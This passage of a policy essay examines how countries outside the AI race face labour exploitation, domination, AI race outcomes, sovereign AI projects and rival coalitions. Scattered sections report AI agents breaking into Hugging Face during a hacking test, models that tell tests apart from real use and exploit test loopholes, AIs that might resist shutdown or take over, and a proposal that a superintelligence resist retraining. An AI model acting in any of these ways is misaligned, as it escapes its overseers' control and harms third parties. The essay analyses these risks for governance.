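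But its choice may not have been entirely free. A bill before Kenya's parliament would limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour abuses. In a petition described by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 35 technology workers say the companies threatened to withdraw their investments unless it passed, and that the president promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama. Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* accuses Meta of lobbying for such protection. These are claims by workers and campaigners, but a country with few other investors would find such pressure hard to resist. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, says the government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has in effect taken Meta's side.

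Officials may also have different interests from the people they represent. The Africa Progress Panel, a group chaired by Kofi Annan, estimated in 2013 that Congo had lost at least $1.36 billion by selling mining assets too cheaply to offshore companies between 2010 and 2012. A minister's signature on such a sale is very weak evidence that the Congolese public got a fair deal.

### The remedies sought

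The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, wants training data classed as a "sovereign resource". In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it says developing countries should control how others mine their national data and should share fairly in the benefits. Such control is practical for hospital records, where a state can require a contract for access, but it would do little about text and speech already copied from the web. It could also give a government power over material that belongs to a minority or to individual patients.

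Researchers at the University of Pretoria led work on the Nwulite Obodo licence, which gives communities more direct control over African language data. Users in developing countries can work with the data freely, but others must offer something in return. The licence would bring in money only if companies respected it or lost in court.

Countries that mine minerals usually want to do more of the processing at home. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, and its exports of processed nickel then grew several times over, though Chinese companies own much of the new industry and coal supplies much of its power. Congo has less reliable electricity than Indonesia, but it supplies a larger share of the world's cobalt than Indonesia does of nickel. It suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October, by which time the price had roughly doubled.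 Very high prices could reduce demand for cobalt, since carmakers already use some batteries that contain none.

Labour campaigners want rules that apply to work all along the supply chain. The Oversight Lab, a group in Nairobi, is asking for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). Workers may gain some bargaining power from a Kenyan ruling that outsourced staff can join unions and benefit from collective agreements (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*).

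Clients can still move work from Nairobi to Accra to escape national rules, so Equidem and others also want large companies to have binding duties in the countries where they are based or sell. France has had such a law since 2017. In September 2026 the French union CGT and two Kenyan groups served formal notice on Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company, over its treatment of workers in Kenya, according to allAfrica's *Une multinationale française mise en accusation par plusieurs associations* (2026). Under the 2017 law, such a notice is the step before a lawsuit. The European Union has a similar directive, but in late 2025 its lawmakers agreed to limit it to the largest companies and delay it until 2029.

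A duty that applied wherever a company bought its data work would remove much of the incentive to move that work to a cheaper country. It would also make human labelling more expensive, which would give companies another reason to automate it.

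## The fear of domination by the states that control the strongest AI

Countries outside the AI race also fear that the states with the strongest AI might become so powerful that other countries could act only with their permission. This could happen even if those states gave data workers and miners fairer terms and never cut anyone off.

### Why a kind master is still a master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed the best-known modern account of domination. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defines domination as the power to interfere with someone's choices more or less at will. Interference means removing one of a person's options, replacing it with a penalised version, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire workers for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election time. The employer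 does not interfere, but the workers can speak freely only because the employer allows it, and a new owner might not.

*The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit, 2016) applies the idea of domination to countries. A benevolent colonial government might protect its subjects well and still rule them as it chooses. A stronger state, a multinational company or a body such as the IMF can also dominate a people that elects its own government. Pettit's test is whether the representatives of different countries can talk straight to each other, without anyone having to sound like a supplicant.

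Pettit thinks the domination of a state is bad only because citizens can't fully control a government that has to keep a foreign power happy. Suppose Kenya's parliament wants to tax American AI services, and ministers drop the bill because Washington could switch off the model Kenyan hospitals use. Nobody has made a threat, but Kenyan voters have lost some control over their own taxes.

*The Domination of States* argues that whoever dominates a state also dominates its people, even if the state doesn't represent them, because they lose some of their power to decide how to govern themselves. It therefore rejects the view that only a state that represents its people can complain of being dominated, which would exclude many states outside the AI race.

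A more basic disagreement is whether unused power can dominate anyone, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) lists among the main disputes about domination. The United States has been able to invade Canada for well over a century, yet Canada has prospered. Pettit can answer that domination comes in degrees, which depend on how much the stronger side would lose by interfering. Invading Canada would be ruinous for the United States, so the power to do it gives Washington limited control over Canadian decisions. AI matters here because it could greatly reduce what a strong state loses by some kinds of interference.

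### From a lead in AI to a decisive advantage

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts what superpowers and middle powers would do if no international agreement prevented dangerous AI development. The argument for domination has four steps:

1. AI becomes decisive for military, cyber and economic strength.
2. The leader's advantage grows, because its AI speeds up its AI research.
3. The leader can then impose terms on other states.
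4. Outside states cannot stop it.

Claims about military strength usually concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early claim of this kind in 2024, in the section of *Situational Awareness* titled *The Free World Must Prevail*. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how AI might neutralise an enemy's nuclear weapons. It could locate the enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that they could be destroyed, or design a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that the enemy could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Even a brilliantly designed missile shield would also have to go through procurement and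 production before it could be used.

In an essay, the research organisation Forethought suggests that superintelligence could leave the United States producing 99% of world output, up from about a quarter now. If output elsewhere stayed the same, the American economy would have to grow roughly 300-fold, which would take nearly two centuries at 3% a year, or about eight years if it doubled every year. Forethought also gives a good reason why this might not happen. AI creates value in combination with factories, skilled staff and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States, so their owners might keep much of the gain.

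A lead in AI could become more valuable without getting longer. Suppose a follower is always six months behind. If AI doubles in ability every year, the leader's models are about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If AI research speeds up until ability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable. But if progress slows to one doubling every five years, the leader's models are only 7% more capable. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* says its predictions become much less certain if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research. A follower can also shorten the lag by theft or distillation.

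Even a huge advantage may not make other countries obey. The United States was vastly stronger than North Vietnam and the Taliban, and both outlasted it. However, many Americans died in those wars and the public lost patience, and AI-controlled weapons might reduce both problems. Forethought argues, more reassuringly, that seizing control of other countries isn't an important American goal. On Pettit's account, this offers little protection, because goals can change with an election.

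Some outside states have leverage over the leading AI state. It needs their chips and machines, its companies want to sell to their customers, and Britain and France have nuclear weapons. Forethought expects this leverage to shrink as the leader pulls ahead. Countries also sometimes give leverage away before they recognise its value. Chatham House, a London think tank, now regards Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain.

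The full argument holds only if every step does, and the case for a lead that keeps growing is still mostly theoretical. But a state could dominate another country to a considerable degree without superintelligence or 99% of world output, for example if it could shut down that country's power grid whenever it liked.

### The cyber and military gaps today

An advantage in AI could most quickly become power over other countries through cyberattacks, because they need no new factories or troops. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies' own security analyses show state-linked groups using AI tools in cyber operations. Governments including those of Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Brazil nominated experts to advise on the report, so this concern is not limited to rich countries.

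Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber capabilities by about half a year, so a ministry that relies on them could face an attacker with better tools. Access to Anthropic's Mythos for defensive work is also uneven. This is good evidence of a gap, but it doesn't show that any state can now break into another's networks at will. The same models also help defenders find and fix flaws that attackers could otherwise use.

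The military gap is harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. The American lead in computing power suggests a large military potential, but it doesn't show how much of that potential has reached working weapons. This uncertainty is itself dangerous, because two rivals may each believe they would win a war.

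Some AI risks cross borders even when no one intends to dominate other countries. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An epidemic started with such help could reach countries where hardly anyone uses AI. Testing has also become less reliable, since models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

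An incident in July 2026 showed that a test at one company can harm another. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The independent evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the test. The damage was far from catastrophic, but developers and governments around the world use the platform.

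### Four ways a race could end

A superpower's allies might hope that it wins the AI race and shares the victory with them, a strategy that *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the ally's patron must build superintelligence before its rival, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. An ally that put the chances of these at 60%, 70% and 80% would give the wager only about a one-in-three chance. Even if the wager succeeded, the ally would have no recourse if the patron later violated its sovereignty.

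A victory could leave other countries rich but dominated. Forethought imagines citizens of middle powers living very well while the American economy is far larger than theirs. To protect the middle powers' freedom, it proposes building the superintelligence to refuse any order to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. This would address Pettit's complaint directly, because it would remove America's power to interfere, which a promise of restraint would leave in place. But the refusal would have to survive every American attempt to retrain, replace or switch off the AI. Forethought admits that this would permanently hand military and political power to a machine, which might seem insane to Americans, and that other countries would find the safeguard very hard to verify.

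The race might also end in a tie. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) includes the possibility that several competitors reach superintelligence at about the same time. With two suppliers, outside states could have some room to bargain, as some non-aligned countries did during the Cold War. In a gloomier scenario from the Dutch institute Clingendael, the world splits between countries that obey Washington and countries that obey Beijing, and the European Union becomes a vassal because it runs its infrastructure and public services on foreign systems.

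*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the usual case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give the winner total dominance, a superpower that expects to lose has a strong reason to go to war before its rival's lead becomes decisive.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that one superpower would attack the other to stop its AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both superpowers have nuclear weapons. But the researchers note that Washington risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it could see its rival's AI improving explosively. The AI race also makes Taiwan's chip factories a more valuable prize in an already dangerous dispute.

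Outside states would suffer badly in such a war. Taiwan could become the battlefield, and countries that host large American or Chinese data centres could become targets. Countries far from the fighting could suffer too. Xia and colleagues, in *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022), estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. An American war with China, which has fewer warheads than Russia, might produce less smoke, and some modellers expect much milder cooling from any given war. Even so, people could starve in countries that import their food and took no part in the AI race.

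The remaining danger is that the developer loses control of its AI and nobody wins. Developers train models by rewarding behaviour that looks right, which doesn't guarantee that a model has the goals they intended. Rendall and colleagues worry most about a superintelligence that harms people as a side effect, for example by using resources they need. It might also resist being switched off, since that would stop it achieving almost any goal. Racing makes loss of control more likely if it leads developers to skimp on safety.

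Nearly four-fifths of the people exposed to such an accident live outside the United States and China. Their governments have no vote on whether a company in California starts its next training run, and they can't protect their citizens by staying out of the race, or even by refusing to use AI at all.

A developer that causes an accident does not dominate anyone, because interference, as Pettit defines it, is intentional. The complaint is closer to one about pollution, which Pettit also addresses. He argues that the freedoms every state can claim do not include contributing one-sidedly to global harms such as climate change, because other states could not then all enjoy their own freedoms. If the risk is real, a unilateral race to build something that might escape control seems to belong in the same category.

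### How fast AI could change the balance of power

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the main method of training AI from human feedback and once led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the decisions on Earth, and that the US president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer after whom the lectures are named, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

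Christiano gave shorter-term figures in *Paul Christiano*, an interview Patel (2026) published a few days later. On the current path, he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. He thought the risk of a takeover in that time was closer to 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. These are expert judgements, with no formula that others could check. Christiano recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, so hostility to the industry is unlikely to explain his estimates.

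Christiano also links the fear of losing control of AI to the fear of a rival winning. He argues that AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while the companies were building it, and the companies would find it very hard to slow down even if their own models were going wrong.

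Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published the opposing view, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, in the same week as the lectures. They agree that AI will transform society, but they expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. On this view, an army with a better model still has to buy equipment, rewrite its procedures and train its officers, and its rivals can adapt in the meantime.

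This would give outside states years to strengthen their own institutions. Kapoor and colleagues think resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover, is the most neglected defence against AI's risks. For example, a hospital that can work for a week without its computers is harder to coerce, no matter who has the best model.

Existing evidence supports parts of both accounts. Bengio and colleagues found that adoption was still very uneven between countries. Patel's interview also discusses why AI companies' revenue growth is slowing although METR says AI progress has doubled. Both observations suggest that organisations take time to make use of better models. But slow adoption protects much less against a cyberattack, and almost not at all against an AI that acts without waiting for an organisation to adopt it.

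Forecasts of AI progress also vary widely. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress by 2030 will slow, continue at recent rates or accelerate dramatically. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts cited by Rendall and colleagues, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though estimates have since moved considerably earlier. A government doesn't need to accept Christiano's figures to take the danger seriously, because even a 1% risk over three years would be far higher than most countries would tolerate from a nuclear power station.

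### Why many governments fear other things more

Few leaders of developing countries put superintelligence first when they spoke at the UN in September 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that AI could be used to wage war, but stressed what it could do for health, schools, farms and productivity.

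Among other governments, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Bangladesh warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide. India defended each country's right to develop its own models, and South Africa linked AI to the processing of African minerals. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, came closer to the fear of domination when she said that every state should have the chance to shape the rules for a technology that affects them all. Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but worried that a slowdown could become a way to keep other countries out.

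Slow economic decline seems nearer and more certain than domination. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes the danger that middle-income countries get stuck in lower-value roles, such as hosting data centres for others. A finance minister can see outsourcing contracts disappear within one term. The minister can improve the power supply or train teachers, but has almost no influence over a training run in California. Spending scarce time on the smaller problem can make sense because the minister can do something about it.

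Security planners sometimes treat decline as seriously as other dangers from AI. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from a Canadian research institute, lists economic and military decline caused by slow adoption of AI alongside a war between superpowers, global tyranny and loss of control. A country that held back from AI because it feared superintelligence could make itself easier to dominate.

Leicht's less flattering explanation, in *The Awareness Gap*, is that middle-power governments don't understand how far and how fast AI is advancing. The two explanations are hard to separate. That September, Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier models, which 22 leaders supported, according to the Norwegian government. Finland and Norway may have backed it because their officials follow AI more closely than Nigeria's do. But they are also rich and have reliable electricity, and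 they would lose much less than Nigeria if AI developed more slowly.

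## How outside states respond: own systems, coalitions and suppliers

Governments outside the AI race can still choose what to build at home, which countries to work with and whose products to buy, and most combine all three approaches.

### What sovereign AI buys

Sovereign AI means data, chips, models or services that a state can control under its own law. Kerry reports that about 46 countries were spending public money on about 135 such projects in 2026. The number of countries depends on what qualifies, and *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) finds active programmes in 52 developing countries alone. It puts state-led commitments across the Global South at more than $200 billion between 2024 and 2026, but warns that such figures are often incomplete or promotional. Even if governments spend the full amount, it will equal only about a third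 of the projected capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2026.

The projects vary enormously in size:

| Project | Computing power | Cost | What is still foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | 34,381 AI chips at 14 cloud companies | About $1.25 billion over five years | The chips |
| Abu Dhabi campus, including Stargate UAE | Up to 5,000 megawatts and 2.5 million chips planned | Well over $100 billion if completed, at Colossus 2's cost per megawatt | The chips and the main partners (OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia) |
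| Cassava Technologies' data centres in five African countries | Unclear, but all of Africa has only about 15,000 AI chips | $700 million | The chips |
| Latam-GPT, led by Chile | Rented time on Amazon's cloud | About $550,000 | The chips, the cloud and the base model, Meta's Llama |

India has about a sixteenth as many chips as Colossus 2 and rents them out at a subsidised 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The Indian company Sarvam used 4,096 chips to train two models for roughly $30 million, and because it trained them from scratch, its engineers know what data went in. India has also committed about $9.1 billion to attract chip factories, but the first factories will make older kinds of chip that are no use for training frontier models.

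The United Arab Emirates (UAE) will have far more computing power than India, but it won't necessarily have more control over it. Reuters reported in 2025 that, under preliminary terms, American companies would use about four-fifths of the chips the United States let the UAE import.

A useful AI project can cost little if someone else has already trained the base model, as Latam-GPT shows. Chile's national AI centre presented it in February 2026 with partners across the region. InkubaLM, from the South African company Lelapa AI, is smaller still, with 400 million parameters, and can run on a smartphone.

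A national model keeps working if a foreign company withdraws its API, and its makers can focus on languages that foreign developers neglect. It offers little protection against a long ban on new chips, since all four projects depend on American-designed chips. It could leave people worse off if ministries had to use it when a stronger open-weight model was free. The spending is easiest to justify for work no foreign developer is likely to do well, such as recognising speech in a language that few paying customers speak.

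### Water, power and emissions

Syed and colleagues estimate the water use and carbon emissions of a modest sovereign cluster in four places. They assume 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs about 1.3 megawatts, or 11.5 million kilowatt-hours a year. To estimate water use, they multiply this by the litres of water that cooling takes per kilowatt-hour. For emissions, they add the electricity for cooling and other overheads, then multiply the total by the carbon dioxide that the national grid emits per kilowatt-hour.

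| Location | Water with evaporative cooling (million litres a year) | Carbon dioxide (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 34.3 | 9,624 |
| Bangladesh | 32.0 | 14,330 |
| India | 22.9 | 13,795 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 1,964 |

These figures come from a model that uses national or regional averages, and the researchers offer them only as order-of-magnitude estimates. Kenya's water figure also implies about 1.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is below the paper's general range of 1.8 to 3 for evaporative cooling.

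The cluster would use 34.3 million litres of water a year, or about 94,000 a day. Syed and colleagues find this alarming in a country as dry as the Emirates, but the average resident uses more than 500 litres a day, so the cluster would need only as much water as fewer than 200 people. But the five-gigawatt campus, with the same cooling and at full load, would use about 200 million litres a day, as much as 400,000 residents. Much of that would have to come from desalination, which takes a lot of energy.

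Immersion cooling, which submerges the chips in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity, cuts the estimated water use by 98%. The Emirates can afford it more easily than Bangladesh.

Emissions from computing depend mostly on the grid. Kenya gets about 90% of its electricity from clean sources, including a lot of geothermal, while Bangladesh burns mostly gas and coal. If Bangladesh rented the same computing power in Sweden, the emissions would fall from 14,330 tonnes to 412. Bangladesh's draft AI policy calls for buying AI chips centrally but doesn't discuss where to put them, although more than a fifth of the country floods in an average year.

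The researchers use these cases to argue that countries face a "sovereignty-sustainability trilemma": no country can maximise control over AI, minimise environmental harm and keep water and power affordable for its citizens all at once. Large projects do face this tension, but the cases don't show that it is unavoidable. Kenya, for example, could run the 1,024-chip cluster on about a thousandth of its peak electricity demand. The researchers also consider the Emirates the most sovereign of the four because it will host the most hardware, even though American companies supply the chips and will probably use most of them.

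For poor countries, Syed and colleagues recommend adapting small models instead of training large ones. They estimate that adapting a model on eight chips for a week uses 1.7 megawatt-hours, while training a frontier model on 25,000 chips for 90 days uses 68,850 megawatt-hours, about 40,000 times as much. This is good advice, but the comparison understates the electricity needed for the small project because it leaves out what another developer used to train the original model.

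### Pooling among middle powers

Several countries could share a cost that none of them would pay alone. If ten countries split the $35.8 billion capital cost of Colossus 2, each would pay about $3.6 billion, roughly the price of a 100,000-chip cluster, for a share in a site with more than five times as many chips. In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. It would cost roughly €30 to 35 billion over its first three years.

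Raising the money may be the easier part. The members would also have to agree on where to put the machines, who could use them and what to do with a dangerous model. They would have to keep paying because the largest sites are growing so fast, and they would still need chips from Nvidia, and therefore the US government's permission.

Middle powers can also pool their bargaining power. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are in the strongest position because AI companies can't do without their chip-making machines, memory and materials. If they acted together, they could ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in return. So far they have moved closer to the United States instead, and all three have joined Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains.

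A large market is another source of leverage. When the European Union passed strict data-protection rules, many companies rebuilt their systems to comply and then used them worldwide. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI rules are less likely to spread this way, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply more paperwork in Europe. Others reply that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires safety measures in the model itself. If making a separate European version costs too much, those measures will reach customers everywhere.

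Minerals give some poorer countries leverage too. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists Chile, Peru and the Democratic Republic of Congo among the main sources of the raw materials for chips, alongside China and Australia. But producers may find it hard to act together. *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (Simanjuntak, 2026) considers what members of the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN could win by negotiating jointly with Washington, such as mineral processing at home, technology transfer, or advance notice before the United States cuts off access to an AI model.

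ASEAN's critical minerals are mostly in Indonesia and the Philippines, so these two countries have the most to offer and need their neighbours least. Malaysia and Cambodia each signed their own trade agreements with the United States in October 2025, and Indonesia did the same in February 2026. ASEAN didn't finish negotiating common rules for digital trade until May, though these might have served as a basis for joint bargaining.

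Leicht thinks middle powers have misjudged what they can achieve. Schwab and colleagues summarise his case:

- The EU's AI Act was the leading attempt to regulate frontier developers from outside, but the EU has repeatedly delayed it, and enforcing it against them is politically risky.
- International agreements can't bind a US government that treats control of its own AI development as a strategic necessity.
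- Technology rules with effects abroad used to succeed partly because few politicians paid attention to them, and AI now gets a great deal of attention.
- Countries without a frontier developer will suffer much of AI's disruption and get few of its gains, so their bargaining position will weaken.

Leicht also considers the push for sovereignty a misjudged reflex that could leave these countries on a "permanent periphery". He thinks they should focus on how people and companies use AI within their borders.

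The record on regulation mostly supports him. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Chatham House also doubts the prospects for global coordination, which it expects to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

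But the critique applies much more strongly to attempts to control American developers than to sharing costs. Five countries that jointly test models, or keep a common reserve of computing power for hospitals, don't need Washington to comply with their demands. They still need to buy chips, and a shared reserve would help little if every member needed it on the same day.

### What Washington offers

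The Trump administration's strategy is to sell other countries the "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications. Under an executive order of July 2025, groups of companies can propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and software, and the government can back the ones it chooses with loans and diplomatic help. A buyer gets a working system quickly, but American law can apply to every layer of it.

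Pax Silica is the diplomatic side of this effort. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and data centres, with the unstated aim of relying less on China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten new members brought it to 24 signatories in June 2026. They included Germany, the Netherlands, the EU, Chile, Argentina, Panama and Kazakhstan.

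The founding declaration is non-binding, so members' original commitments were light. At the June summit, 35 countries also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan. The signatories expressed their "desire" to pursue an approach to AI policy that promotes innovation.

In November, the United States and nine partners went further with the San Francisco Declaration. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the ten countries agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, coordinate against economic coercion and rely less on vulnerable suppliers. They also plan a joint list of technologies to protect more closely, according to Free Press Journal's *India Joins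 US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration*. The list could eventually limit what members sell to China or let Chinese companies buy.

In return, countries get membership in the coalition and, in a few cases, a project. Prokerala's *AI security* (2026) gives three examples from Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge: a $50 million cargo-tracking system for Panama, a manufacturing course developed with Stanford University, and an industrial zone in the Philippines.

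The money is small and uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no public record of how much the department had spent. Divided equally, the $250 million would be about $10 million per signatory, a tiny fraction of the price of a large AI cluster. The $50 million for Panama is a maximum, and must also cover any expansion of the system to other countries.

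The Philippine zone is the most substantial and most disputed offer. It would cover about 4,000 acres at New Clark City, north of Manila. The government estimates that it could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, about six times the limit for Google's original data centre in Santiago. Maxwell reports that more than 70 organisations have joined a network against the project, and that opponents fear it will displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

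Membership doesn't guarantee access to American models. India, Japan and Britain had joined before the June 2026 order cut them off from Anthropic's newest models. Simanjuntak reports that India then asked for assurances that this wouldn't happen again. US officials have also sent mixed messages about sovereignty. In February the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, offered to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy. Helberg has since called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and urged countries to rely on partnership with the United States.

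In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the initiative but notes that critics call it unfocused and US-centred and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

### What Beijing offers

China presents its cheap open-weight models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries. Much of their appeal is that a ministry in any country can download one without joining a coalition, but the ministry has no guarantee of future releases.

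China has also founded a rival institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Tanzania, Iran and Togo, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

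Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that China offered training, research partnerships and shared open-source models when it first proposed the organisation in 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the final agreement in general terms, such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and mentions no budget, voting rules or specific duties. Members have therefore joined mostly because they expect future help. For a country with few AI specialists, training could be worth more than the models, which are free anyway.

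An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said that China was making inroads in South-East Asia through such training and that it portrayed itself as speaking for countries left behind. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, similarly attacks the American coalition as an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

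### States that join both sides, or neither

Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026, and its government celebrated the country as the first member from its region (Government of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*, 2026). Three weeks later, Kazakhstan became a founding member of WAICO in Shanghai.

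This is hedging, which means keeping good relations with rival powers so that a break with either would not be a disaster. Indonesia hedges differently. It helped found WAICO and has a trade agreement with the United States that covers critical minerals, but it had not joined Pax Silica by the June summit. A bilateral deal like this gives a country investment and market access without requiring it to side publicly with Washington.

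Singapore has joined the American coalition while trading heavily with China. In a 2026 survey cited by Simanjuntak, 66.3% of Singaporean respondents said they would choose China over the United States if they had to, up from 47.1% a year earlier. In the Philippines, 76.8% chose the United States. The survey covers people in research, business, government and similar fields, so it reflects elite opinion more than public opinion. The two governments signed the same declaration for nearly opposite reasons, and their signatures are weak evidence of what either country would do in a crisis.

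Most countries have joined neither group. Canada, for example, attended the launch of Pax Silica as a guest but has not become a full member. At the end of July 2026, Pax Silica had 24 signatories and WAICO had 37, which left about 130 of the UN's 193 members outside both, although the EU's signature partly covers some of them.

Some of these countries may be waiting for better terms, and many probably have more urgent things to do. Cai and Guan think developing countries are unlikely to form a third bloc soon, because these countries' abilities and needs differ too much. They expect looser cooperation on particular problems, such as affordable computing power and data in local languages.

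Hedging is easy at present because neither group demands much. That could change if Pax Silica's joint list leads to trade restrictions. Kazakhstan was not among the first ten countries to sign the San Francisco Declaration. If Washington made signing it a condition of further benefits, Kazakhstan might have to choose between American chips and Chinese customers. Hedging also works better for countries that both powers want. A poor country with no important minerals, ports or customers may get no offer from either side.

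### Managed interdependence

Since no country can control every layer of AI, Kerry and colleagues at Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies recommend "managed interdependence". A state would control the few layers where losing access would do the most harm, and buy the rest from several suppliers.

A government can decide whether to pay for a backup AI service by comparing its price with the losses it would prevent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a health ministry estimates a 5% chance each year of losing its AI service. Each day without the service costs $200,000, and switching to another supplier takes 60 days. The expected loss is 0.05 × $200,000 × 60, or $600,000 a year. A tested backup that the ministry can switch to in two days cuts the expected loss to $20,000, so it is worth up to $580,000 a year. The same reasoning would rarely justify a factory for advanced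 chips, which costs billions of dollars and protects against a threat that takes years to do its full damage.

For a country like Kenya, this might mean keeping control of health and identity records, running a tested open-weight model on local machines and employing enough engineers to switch between systems. It could buy cloud services from two or more companies and accept that its chips will be foreign. Cai and Guan suggest that contracts with foreign suppliers include clauses against lock-in. These could require a supplier to hand over data in a standard format and give several months' notice before ending a service.

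However, a contract can't override the law of the supplier's home country, so a notice period would not have kept Anthropic's models running in June 2026. One order from Washington can cover several American suppliers, so diversifying properly may mean buying from China as well. The United States could make that difficult for countries that want its best chips.

The approach also needs skilled staff to test and maintain the backups. India can employ many such people, but Fiji would probably have to share a team with its neighbours.

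## Schemes to share computing power and money

A country that can't afford its own chips, backup systems or engineers might get them from richer countries or from AI companies. Dennis, Manning and colleagues call this "benefit sharing" in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025). It can mean sharing the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, or the money AI earns. Some forms give the recipient much more control than others.

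### What a donor can take back

| What the donor shares | Who keeps control | Whether the donor can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The recipient, within any conditions | Future payments only |
| Cloud credits | The cloud company | Yes, within hours |
| Time on a common cluster | The cluster's board and the host country | Yes, by a board decision or the host's order |
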